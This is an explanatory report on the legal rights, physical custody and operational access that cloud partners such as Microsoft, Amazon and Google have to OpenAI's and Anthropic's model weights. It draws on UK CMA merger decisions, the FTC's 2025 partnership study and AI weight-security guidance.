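# Cloud and investor partners' rights to, and copies of, frontier AI model weights

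## What model weights are, and three ways another company can reach them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large model has billions or trillions of them. Code determines which calculations the model carries out, and the weights supply values for those calculations, so a working model needs both. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, available in the online AI legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

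A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent computers from the very large cloud companies known as hyperscalers, mainly Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They also sell their models through these companies and take investment from them. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined three of these relationships (Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic). None of the five companies then offered the weights of its flagship models for public download. Customers sent requests and received answers, while the weights stayed on machines the customers did not run. Those machines often belong to a host, meaning any company whose equipment stores or runs a developer's weights, whether or not it has invested in the developer.

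### A file that nobody can call back

On disk, weights are ordinary data, and their size follows from a simple multiplication:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits (two bytes), so a model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up about 2.1 terabytes. Rounding every parameter to 8 bits (one byte) halves this to about 1.05 terabytes but loses some precision. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, also reported in its study of how to secure model weights that frontier models reach terabytes in size. For GPT-4, it relied on an outside estimate rather than a figure from OpenAI.

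RAND thought this size helped defenders, because a very large transfer is easier to notice and stop. That is reasonable when a thief has to get the file out through a connection the developer monitors, but size is much less of a safeguard against a company that hosts the weights. The host may run the monitoring itself, and training and serving AI models already involve moving huge volumes of data within and between data centres. A single large disk can hold 2.1 terabytes, and a link running at 10 gigabits per second can transfer that much in 28 minutes.

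SecurityWeek, a trade publication, pointed out that a skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering anything, so the owner may never learn of the theft. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses paid access to its model, but it can't disable a copy on another company's disk, even if it knows the copy exists. It can demand deletion, and a court might order it, but neither can reliably check that no other copies exist. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

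The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (reproduced unofficially in Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025) reflects the same difficulty. Developers that sign it agree to protect a model until its parameters are publicly downloadable or securely deleted. The code exempts models weaker than one that anyone can already download.

### What it takes to run a copy

RAND noted that someone who obtains the weights still needs computing power for inference (running the trained model) and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into). It considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, many employees need to know it, and an outsider might work it out from how the weights are arranged.

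Running a copied model costs far less than training one from scratch. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an inference cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These are 2024 figures, and that year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the cost of the next models at close to $1 billion. The price per token understates the cost of getting started, because the whole model normally has to fit into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. If each accelerator had 100 gigabytes of memory, the 2.1-terabyte version would need at least 21 of them and the 8-bit version at least 11, not counting working space. Getting that much hardware would be a serious obstacle for a lone thief but trivial for a hyperscaler.

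The chips also have to suit the software. As the FTC explained, programs written for one kind of accelerator do not necessarily run on another, and Nvidia's widely used CUDA platform works only with Nvidia chips. A company that obtained weights with code for Amazon's Trainium chips would need to rewrite the code before running the model on Nvidia chips. This takes skilled engineers and time, but no new training run.

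If a model's weights are encrypted, a company needs the key as well as a copy of the file to use them. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a guidance document, advises organisations that run AI to archive encrypted copies of each release and to store the encryption keys separately, in a secure vault or a dedicated hardware module.

A copy of the weights is usable if its holder also has the keys, code and suitable hardware to run it without the developer's help. An encrypted backup may contain the same weights as a model that is answering customers' questions, but only the running model is clearly close to being usable by the company that owns the machine.

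### How weights come to sit on a host's machines

During training, a program feeds data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights. A frontier model is far too large for one chip, so the developer spreads the work across many chips that constantly exchange results, and the current weights are held in those chips' memory throughout. Because long runs can crash, developers also regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots from which training can resume. Each checkpoint contains the full model at that moment, and a late one may be nearly as valuable as the finished model.

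In January 2025 the FTC reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not sell the AI chips they designed, and that developers could use them only through those companies' clouds. A developer training a model on these chips therefore had to do so on the cloud company's equipment.

During storage, the finished weights stay on disk until a machine loads them. RAND recommends regular backups in secure locations, so good security practice increases the number of copies. Encryption works best at this stage because a disk can hold a file for years without anyone decrypting it, and a developer that rents the disk can keep the key.

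To serve a model, a machine has to load the weights into its accelerators and calculate with them. A busy model needs many such machines, often in several regions. Customers often use models through a managed model service, a cloud product that passes their requests to a model without giving them its weights. Examples are Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, and Microsoft's model offerings on Azure. The host may still have access to the weights even though the customer doesn't. Some machine in the chain has to hold them in memory, and ordinary accelerators can only calculate with decrypted weights, so the decryption key has to reach that machine in some form. Confidential computing tries to prevent this exposure by keeping data encrypted and isolated even while in use. RAND also warned that the need to keep a commercial model constantly available online limits how far its developer can isolate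 it.

A serving host can therefore usually get a usable copy more easily than a storage host. How easily depends on who controls the software, the keys and the administrator accounts.

### Legal right, physical custody and operational access

To say that a cloud company "has" a model can mean at least three things.

A **legal right** is permission under contract to use, copy, modify or sell a model or the methods behind it. If a developer licenses its model to a company but never delivers the file, the company could enforce the licence in court, but its engineers can't yet run the model. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is the best-known right in this field, but the licence alone does not establish where any copy is stored.

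Rights can also extend to the techniques and design knowledge used to build AI systems. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights with this knowledge, which is scattered across source code, documents, conversations and people's memories. It makes little sense to count copies of a method, as one might try to do with a file of weights.

**Physical custody** is control of the machines or storage that hold a copy. A data-centre landlord may have it without a licence, because the landlord owns the building, and perhaps the racks, and could remove a disk. If the tenant had encrypted the disk and kept the key elsewhere, the landlord could not read the 2.1 terabytes of data on it.

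**Operational access** is the practical ability of a company's staff or systems to read, copy or run the weights. For example, an engineer with administrator privileges on a hosting company's serving machine may be able to copy the decrypted weights from memory, even if the company's contract gives it no right to use the model for itself.

People who operate a model can have different levels of access to its weights. According to RAND's 2024 study, most uses of weights do not require unrestricted read access to the whole file, so a developer can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. An operator might be able to restart a model or send it requests without being able to export it, while an administrator with full control of the machine has more access. Unless the contract or technical documentation specifies what access a host's staff have, readers cannot infer it from the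 fact that the company "runs" the model.

Rights, custody and access also carry different risks for the developer. The holder of a right may exercise it years later, after the two companies have become rivals. If another company buys the holder, the right may pass to the buyer if the contract allows. Encryption does not protect the developer if the contract requires it to hand over both the file and the key. With custody, the risk is that an intruder breaks into the storage or someone steals the hardware. Access can be abused by an employee or by an outsider using an employee's stolen credentials.

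Security guidance mostly addresses the last two. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists storing weights on secure servers, which concerns custody, separately from encrypting them and limiting access to authorised staff, which concerns who can read them. The European code defines exfiltration as access or transfer by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. California's law likewise refers to *unauthorised* access, modification and exfiltration. A partner that copies a model under a valid licence falls outside both definitions.

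One of the three can also lead to another. A right to receive a copy becomes custody when the developer delivers the file, and custody of a serving machine can become access if the host's administrators can read its memory. Someone who steals the weights may have a usable copy without any right to it.

### No public register

No public register records which companies hold copies of which frontier weights, and the closest disclosure rules do not require this information. California's law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, and the largest developers must also summarize their risk assessments. The report need not name the hosts or anyone else who holds the weights. The law also does not count it as deployment when a developer makes a model available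 to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, so placing weights on a rented training cluster would seem to trigger no report.

The same law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law's category for weight theft covers only thefts that result in death or bodily injury. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual summaries that begin in 2027 will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Large developers must publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by internal or external parties, though they may redact it to protect trade secrets or their own security.

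In Europe, developers that have signed the code keep detailed documentation of their models. On request, they give the items meant for regulators to the EU's AI Office, which must keep them confidential. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it.

US federal policy has moved towards voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 included reporting requirements for developers of "dual-use" foundation models, broadly those with both civilian and dangerous applications. It was revoked on 20 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* and the notes to the US Code at CustomsMobile. A new order in June 2026 set up voluntary programmes for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, noted that it did not address a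 national reporting and disclosure standard, which the administration had named as a priority some months earlier. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quoted a clause under which nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The facts have to come from documents written for other purposes. Competition reviews and investment agreements mainly cover the partners' rights. Computing contracts can show whose machines a developer uses, and product documentation sometimes explains who operates them. Security experiments test what an administrator could do with a machine, not what any company's administrators have done. The gaps in these sources are often deliberate. The FTC, for example, could demand the partners' internal documents, but it aggregated or anonymised what it published to protect their trade secrets.

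## What UK and European competition reviews reveal about partners' rights

Between May 2024 and March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, decided five cases about deals between a hyperscaler and an AI developer. Three concerned Microsoft's deals with OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection, and two Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. The CMA could demand contracts and internal documents that outsiders never see, and it published its reasoning, so its decisions are a good source on what the partners are allowed to do with the developers' models.

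Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can act only on a "relevant merger situation". This requires that two companies have ceased to be distinct, meaning that one has gained some degree of control over the other. In addition, either the target's UK turnover must exceed a threshold (£70 million in the Anthropic cases) or the two companies together must supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. Time limits also apply.

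The lowest degree of control is material influence, the ability to sway a company's strategy and market behaviour. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that strategy, and the highest is outright legal control. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, a company can gain material influence without buying shares, because a commercial contract may make the other side depend on it.

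The CMA considered licences as one possible source of that dependence, because a partner has leverage over a developer that needs the partner's permission to sell its technology to others. To assess this leverage, the CMA did not need to establish whether a partner had ever received a copy of the weights. Its published decisions on OpenAI and Anthropic never mention model weights. They reveal legal rights only incidentally, and they touch on physical custody only where a contract determines whose machines the developer must use.

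### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

The fullest account is the CMA's decision of 5 March 2025, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies signed a Joint Development and Commercialisation Agreement. They replaced it in March 2021 and again in January 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. The 2023 version runs for about eight years, into 2030. The CMA removed the size of the 2021 investment at the companies' request, but it gave a total of $13 billion for the three rounds, which puts the 2021 investment at about $2 billion. Contract terms are also missing from the decision, and they cannot be calculated in the same way.

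Over these three agreements, OpenAI gained more freedom to sell its own work. In 2019, Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising new technology from the partnership. The 2021 agreement also let OpenAI commercialise something, but the CMA redacted what it was. By 2023, both companies could exploit OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) independently, subject to several restrictions, and they shared the revenue.

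Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's IP. The licence excluded other companies, but OpenAI kept identical rights for itself. It did not cover certain IP, including IP relating to artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI able to match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI kept the exclusive rights to that IP. The CMA did not publish the contract's definition of AGI or the procedure for deciding that OpenAI had built it, so readers cannot tell how advanced a model could be and still fall under the licence.

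The CMA also did not list what counted as OpenAI's IP. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into products such as its Copilot assistant, so a licence for that purpose probably covered the models. But Microsoft could build those products by sending requests to a copy that OpenAI runs, so it could have held the licence without receiving the weight files.

The contract term most likely to settle this is a duty of disclosure. According to the CMA, OpenAI had to disclose certain things to Microsoft, but the published sentence breaks off before naming them. If the missing words cover weights and code, Microsoft had a right to receive a usable copy. If they cover inventions or research results, Microsoft learned how the models worked but had no claim to the files under this clause. Both readings fit the surrounding text. Another sentence breaks off after "Neither Party can make OpenAI's models". It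 may be a ban on releasing the models publicly, though that completion is a guess. Such a ban would make most sense if Microsoft had copies it could release, but lawyers often bind both sides to a rule as a precaution.

### Azure as the only host, until January 2025

The evidence on custody is firmer. The 2023 terms required OpenAI to host all its models and services only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft was also the exclusive supplier of computing power for OpenAI's research, products and API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. If the companies kept to these terms, OpenAI's weights were on machines supplied by Microsoft throughout training and customer use.

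Operational access is a separate matter, and the CMA did not report who held the encryption keys or administrator accounts on those machines. It said the two companies jointly developed supercomputing technology and had arrangements to help Microsoft integrate new models into its software, but its description of how those arrangements worked is blank. Engineers from both companies evidently worked closely together, which makes some access by Microsoft staff plausible but doesn't establish it.

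On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced that it had replaced its exclusivity over OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. Microsoft gets the first chance to supply any new capacity OpenAI needs, and OpenAI may go elsewhere for the shortfall. Microsoft also agreed that OpenAI could build additional capacity with other suppliers, primarily for research and training, but API workloads had to stay on Azure. The looser terms made room for the Stargate Project, a new company that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on infrastructure for OpenAI, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX among its first funders.

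These changes affected custody of the weights far more than legal rights to them. Companies other than Microsoft could now supply the machines used to train OpenAI's models, while Microsoft still hosted the copies that answered API requests. In March 2025 the CMA still listed the exclusive licence among the partnership's current features. It also described the older rule that OpenAI must host everything on Azure, but did not explain how much of that rule still applied after the January announcement. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated the licence later in 2025.

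### "A high level of material influence"

The CMA opened its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) on 8 December 2023, after Microsoft had backed Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive, and invited comments from anyone interested. Microsoft acknowledged during the case that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, so the CMA had to decide whether this influence had since grown into control.

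The UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at three sources of power: Microsoft's investment and role in governance, its supply of computing power, and its IP and commercialisation rights. It concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but could not determine it. OpenAI had found new investors and struck deals that did not suit Microsoft. The law firm Macfarlanes also noted that independent directors had joined OpenAI's board and that Microsoft had given up its observer seat in July 2024.

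The CMA's assessment of IP rights is only four paragraphs long and deals almost entirely with leverage. Key words are missing, but the context suggests that Microsoft and OpenAI at first played down certain provisions under which one needed the other's consent. The CMA then read their internal documents and found "numerous instances" of something it did not publish. Two examples are partly legible. In early 2023, OpenAI proposed a collaboration with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. OpenAI discussed the proposal with Microsoft, and it did not go ahead. The software company apparently built its product on OpenAI's API instead. Also in early 2023, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have eventually been content with a deal between the two.

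The CMA concluded from these examples that Microsoft can influence some aspect of OpenAI's ability to act, but gaps in the text obscure both the aspect and the action. The legible parts concern Microsoft's power over OpenAI's dealings with third parties. They show that Microsoft's rights mattered in practice, but give no example of Microsoft demanding, receiving or running a copy of a model.

The companies' own statements also need some caution, because each company described the relationship in the way that helped it at the time. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. In September 2024 it made a very different submission about Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs", which the CMA did not name. OpenAI was by then preparing to restructure, and it argued that Microsoft had an incentive to exploit its leverage over those plans. Microsoft told the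 CMA in January 2025 that in practice it was no longer OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power.

### What Amazon and Google may do with Claude

Amazon's rights over Claude, Anthropic's family of models, look much narrower. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (27 September 2024) covers Amazon's $4 billion investment in notes that can convert into non-voting shares. Anthropic gave Amazon a non-exclusive licence to use its models in Amazon services and made a long-term commitment to offer current and future models through Bedrock, Amazon's managed model service.

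Amazon said publicly that its developers and engineers would use the licence to access Anthropic's models through Bedrock and build them into Amazon's products. By that account, Amazon's product teams are in much the same position as an outside customer, so the licence doesn't prove that Anthropic delivered weights for Amazon to use as it liked. The weights are on the machines behind Bedrock because of the commitment to offer Claude there, and they would be there even if Amazon had no right to use the model in its own products.

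Amazon also had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The next term is redacted in the full decision but appears in the CMA's separate summary of *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*. Anthropic must notify Amazon first of any potential change of control, so that Amazon has a set period in which to make a counteroffer. This right concerns the company rather than its models, but it could matter more for the weights than the licence does, since whoever buys Anthropic gets everything it owns. The other redactions in these decisions may hide terms of similar importance.

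The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes Anthropic's arrangements with Google, which Alphabet owns. Google held non-voting shares and convertible notes in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power and distributed Claude through its Vertex AI service, all on non-exclusive terms. The CMA had listed a licence for Amazon to use Claude in its own products, but it listed none for Google. Google may not have had one, and it had less need of one because it makes the competing Gemini models. A side letter gave Google at least three further rights. The CMA published part of one, a right of consultation like Amazon's, and redacted the others completely.

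The history of that side letter suggests that regulators may not know every term. Google and Anthropic signed the first version in October 2022. The CMA learned of the rights in it on 18 April 2024, and only because it was looking into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. It invited comments on Google's partnership that summer. According to its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), it formally opened the case on 24 October and closed it on 19 November.

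The CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. Staff at the two companies were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters in carrying out the computing and distribution agreements. This is weak but relevant evidence about custody of the weights, because it is consistent with Google's engineers helping Anthropic run models on Google's hardware. The CMA did not examine what those engineers could read.

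### More hosts, less dependence

The law firm Weil noted that the CMA relied heavily on the fact that Google's agreements were non-exclusive. Anthropic bought computing power from both Amazon and Google and sold Claude through both of their clouds as well as directly, so no single supplier could dictate terms to it. This eases competition concerns but makes the weights harder to secure, because each additional cloud that trains or serves a model needs its own copy.

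Microsoft's investment in Mistral, a French developer, was much smaller. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) concerned €15 million of bonds that would have given Microsoft less than 1% of the company, and Mistral's commitment to use Azure and sell its leading commercial models there. Azure was the first outside distributor of Mistral Large, then the company's most advanced model. Within three months, Amazon's Bedrock and the data company Snowflake also offered it. The CMA found no material influence and did not need to examine how each distributor obtained or ran the model. A company can evidently host a developer's best model with almost no stake in the developer, so shareholdings are a poor guide to who holds the weights.

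### A licence that came with the staff

In March 2024 Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to the IP of Inflection, the developer of a chatbot called Pi. It also hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two of its founders, and so gained the people who knew how to use that IP. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the licence covered all of Inflection's existing IP relevant to developing models and chatbots. A footnote introduces a list of what this included, but the list is blank.

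Microsoft said it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. That explanation would hold whether or not Microsoft received any weights. Inflection still owned its IP and could license it to others. But the licence covered "the entirety" of the IP relevant to developing models, and it would be surprising if that excluded the finished models. Microsoft had also hired the engineers who built those models and gained access to computing clusters as part of the deal, so if it received the model files, it had everything needed for a usable copy.

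Microsoft's licence covered Inflection's IP only as it stood on the date of the agreement. The CMA observed that technology in this field can quickly become obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing it, and considered the team more important than the licence. A partner with continuing rights to new models, such as Microsoft had with OpenAI, is in a stronger position than one licensed only for existing IP. Amazon is too, because its access to Claude through Bedrock extends to future generations.

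### Cases that closed before the details mattered

The CMA found that it had jurisdiction in only one of the five cases, Inflection, where it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. In the others it stopped once one of the legal conditions failed, sometimes early. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA could find no market in which Amazon and Anthropic together reached a 25% share. It therefore did not decide whether Amazon had material influence, although it thought Amazon's rights could in principle contribute to such a finding. Its published discussion of the licence contains only that view and a few sentences of description.

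EU and German regulators published even less about Microsoft's licence from OpenAI than the CMA did. Fortune (2024) reported that European regulators saw no need for a formal investigation of the partnership because it did not meet the definition of a takeover. EU merger law requires control, a stricter test than the UK's material influence. Germany's Federal Cartel Office concluded in November 2023 that Microsoft gained significant influence over OpenAI in 2019, but that OpenAI did too little business in Germany at the time for merger control to apply.

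Critics thought the CMA too lenient with Microsoft. Foxglove, a British campaign group, complained that the CMA had held the case for over a year and then dropped it within weeks of a former Amazon executive becoming its interim chair. Many people understood the result as a clearance, as in the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025). Anticipating this reading, the CMA stressed in its summary of *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* that it had found only that the partnership did not qualify for a merger review, and had not concluded that it was free of competition concerns.

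That reply is legally correct, but the critics have a point about timing. The CMA did not investigate Microsoft's investment in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, or in February 2023, when Microsoft sent it a briefing note on the new agreement. By the time it did investigate, too many years had passed for it to act on the original acquisition of influence. It then found that Microsoft lacked control, relying particularly on the looser computing terms, which Microsoft had announced six weeks before the decision. An in-depth inquiry would probably have made more of the contract public, although the companies could have asked for the same redactions.

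The CMA has since turned to Microsoft under a different power. Its *Proposed decision*, published in October 2026, would designate Microsoft as having "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the CMA impose rules on how the company behaves. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027.

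## What the US Federal Trade Commission found in the partners' internal documents

The UK regulator read the partners' contracts to decide whether it could review their deals as mergers. The FTC was conducting a study, so it did not have to prove control or accuse anyone of breaking the law. Its staff examined the companies' internal documents about the partnerships as well as their signed agreements. The FTC's report gives much more detail than the UK decisions about technology passing from developers to cloud companies, but it rarely names the companies involved.

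On 25 January 2024 the FTC announced compulsory orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had 45 days to respond. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for research without a specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC had no merger filings for the deals between these companies. The lawyers Weber and Levesque (2025), in *Cloud service-AI partnerships*, attribute this to how the companies structured them. Microsoft's investment did not give it control of OpenAI, which, as a nonprofit, was exempt from filing. Google and Amazon bought Anthropic notes that required no filing until they converted into shares.

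The FTC ordered the companies to hand over every agreement between the partners, including side letters, and documents showing how much influence each company had over the other. The orders also covered senior managers' analyses of the deals, their papers since January 2022 on exclusivity and privileged access, and anything the companies had given other governments. None of these requests mentions model weights, encryption keys or who administers the machines. But the request for agreements covered any clause requiring a developer to deliver its weights, so the staff would probably have seen one if it existed.

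The companies supplied material through September 2024, and the FTC's Office of Technology published its report on 17 January 2025. The staff cautioned that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis.

### How far the anonymity can be undone

Most findings in the report concern "at least one" partnership or "multiple" partnerships. Since there were only three, "multiple" means two or three. Anthropic was the developer in two of them, so any finding about multiple partnerships must cover Anthropic's dealings with Amazon, Google or both.

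The phrase "at least one" is less helpful because it could refer to any of the three. Two findings worded this way may concern different partnerships, so readers cannot combine them into a profile of one company. For example, if one finding is that a cloud company had engineers inside its partner's teams, and another is that a cloud company planned to train on its partner's outputs, the findings may or may not describe the same company.

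### Access to models, methods and source code

FTC staff described AI models, training methods and related source code as valuable IP, and called them core technologies. The finding most relevant to weights is that multiple partnerships gave the cloud partner access to some of these technologies, in certain cases with rights to test or commercialise them. Amazon or Google must therefore have had access to some of Anthropic's core technologies. The UK decisions had shown that Amazon could use Claude in its services and that both companies could sell it, but had revealed little about any deeper access.

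It is hard to tell how much deeper this access went. A cloud company can test a model or build it into products without holding its weights, and rights to commercialise a model might mean only selling it through Bedrock or Vertex AI. The finding establishes that at least two cloud partners had some kind of access, but not that either received a copy of the weights.

The documents also indicated that cloud partners would get direct access to model specifications, development methods, and processes for testing and deploying models. The staff defined "specifications" as descriptions of, and requirements for, a software product, so the term does not appear to include weights. Their example was OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The deployment processes matter more here because a company that knows how to deploy a model already has part of what it needs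 to turn a file of weights into a usable copy.

Early in one partnership, a cloud company listed possible collaborations, including sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights" (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training) and making the partner's models available for a kind of research that the FTC staff redacted. Some research, such as studying a model's internal calculations, requires the weights or a special interface to them, while other research needs only the model's answers. The redacted word might have shown which kind the company meant.

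The strongest hint that developers delivered model files is near the end of the report, in a list of what the partners shared. The list includes generative AI models and development methods. The methods reached the cloud companies through, for instance, "explicit model sharing agreements" and exchanges of employees. A model's answers reveal relatively little about how its developer built it, so an agreement that passes on methods by sharing a model suggests more than ordinary customer access and makes it more likely that at least one cloud partner received weights. But the staff did not describe the agreements' terms and may have used "sharing" loosely.

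The cloud companies had good reasons to want such access. One saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Executives at one company agreed in a meeting that it made little sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. A company that gives up building its own model has particular reason to want to be able to keep using its partner's if the two fall out. The report quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, claiming that Microsoft had the rights to do so.

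### Engineers inside the partner's teams

At least one partnership allowed the two companies to exchange employees. These employees could join teams at the partner company, develop products with them and spend most of their time there. One of the five companies described embedded employees as "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about IP and technology.

Another document described an interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner to make models run faster, improve fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), support training and research new architectures. These jobs require different levels of access to the weights. An engineer can do much of the work of speeding up a model using random numbers instead of the real weights, because the calculations take about as long either way. Fine-tuning changes the real weights, so an engineer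 working on it has to run programs that read and write them, but the developer could allow this without letting the engineer copy the results elsewhere.

Embedded engineers could thus have operational access to a partner's weights without their employer holding a copy under its own control. They can certainly bring knowledge back to their employer, such as a training technique or the settings that make a model run well on a certain chip. If the employer also has a licence to the weights, or already stores them, this knowledge makes it easier to run the model without the developer's help.

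Joint work on chips brings the cloud company's engineers into closer contact with the AI developer's models. The FTC quoted a public statement by Sam Altman that OpenAI had worked with Microsoft to refine its Maia chip and test it with OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it was working closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, on future generations of Trainium. Testing a chip with a real model requires loading that model's weights into the chip's memory. Altman did not say which models OpenAI used, where the tests took place or who controlled the machines.

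### Training on a partner's answers

At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. It wrote internally that this could speed up its development and help it understand the value of high-quality training data. Training one model to imitate another's answers is called distillation. It can transfer some of the original model's abilities without copying its weights, and the cloud company owns the new model's weights.

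The plan does not show whether the cloud company held its partner's weights, because the company could have collected answers through an API without them. Holding the weights would have let it generate as many answers as its hardware allowed. The staff did not report whether the company carried out the plan or whether the contract allowed it.

One of the companies also described a risk that cloud partners would end up "cloning" their developer partners' research efforts. In context, this seems to mean using inside knowledge to repeat a developer's work, rather than copying a file.

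In a blog post published with the staff report, the FTC asked how cloud companies share information between their AI development arms, investment divisions and cloud teams. The staff report does not answer that question, or say whether the people who administer the machines holding a partner's weights are separated from the people building the cloud company's own models. That separation would matter to partners because all three cloud companies develop models that compete with theirs.

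### Why parity clauses put copies on more machines

Some agreements required parity, meaning the developer could not treat the cloud partner worse than its own service or, in some cases, than other clouds. One cloud company listed what it had sought on price, features, customer support, marketing and the regions where customers could use the models. The list's "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the developer's own service.

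According to the FTC, at least one partnership effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud, and from drawing customers to its own API by offering substantially better models there. Weber and Levesque read the clause as a way for the cloud partner to exercise control. The clause also affects how many copies of the weights exist and how soon they reach other companies.

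A cloud company that runs the model on its own machines needs the weights by launch day, and in practice earlier, so that engineers can load and test them. Suppose a developer sells its models directly and through two clouds, both of which run the models themselves and have a right to simultaneous release. Each launch then needs at least three working installations. If the developer releases four new models or updates a year, it has to deliver weights to the two clouds eight times. Parity across regions would require more copies, because each cloud would need to load the model in every region where the developer's own customers could use it.

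A parity clause also removes a security option. A developer that doubts a host's defences might prefer to launch a powerful model on its own systems first and let the host have it a few months later. Under the clause the FTC described, the developer would have to delay the launch for everyone or persuade its partner to waive the right. Models the developer keeps for internal use seem to fall outside the clause, although it may still train them on the partner's machines.

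This reasoning holds only if the cloud company runs the model. If its service only forwards customers' requests to machines that the developer operates, both companies can launch on the same day without the cloud company receiving a new copy.

The staff redacted the name of the partnership that had the clause. Parity with other clouds fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, because Anthropic already sold Claude through both Amazon and Google, while OpenAI was tied to Microsoft's Azure. This is only a guess, since a contract can provide for future rivals.

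Terms like these can also change quickly. The report described Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but Microsoft announced looser terms four days after the report came out. The documents end in September 2024, so they don't cover the agreements that now govern the partnerships.

### What the commissioners disagreed about

All five commissioners voted to let the staff issue the report. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the press release that the report showed how partnerships with big technology companies can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key inputs and reveal sensitive information.

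The two Republican commissioners objected to part of the staff report. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, welcomed the evidence from company documents but dissented from section 5, on the partnerships' possible effects on competition. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about those partnerships. The staff had conceded that analyzing competitive effects was beyond the report's scope. He wrote that readers should skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

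Section 5 contains the reference to model sharing agreements. Ferguson's objection is weaker against that passage than against the rest, because the passage describes what the partners had already exchanged rather than predicting what they might do. His objection applies more strongly to the staff's suggestion that cloud companies might use the information to build competing products.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared Ferguson's concerns but proposed that future work instead examine whether agreements between cloud companies and developers might include terms that restrict free speech in consumer products. Neither she nor Ferguson mentioned the security of model weights.

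### The FTC's later investigations

Lawyers disagreed about what would follow. The firm Squire Patton Boggs thought the Republican statements pointed to closer scrutiny of the large technology companies' role in AI. In an analysis published in August 2025, Weber and Levesque considered a case against the partnerships unlikely if it could hold back AI development. By then, Ferguson had become chair and President Trump had fired the two remaining Democratic commissioners.

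The closest thing to a follow-up is an antitrust investigation of Microsoft that began before the staff report came out. Bloomberg's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) described an inquiry into businesses including cloud computing and software licensing. Khan had personally approved the demand for information, and Fortune (2025) reported that Ferguson and his new head of competition would now decide how to proceed.

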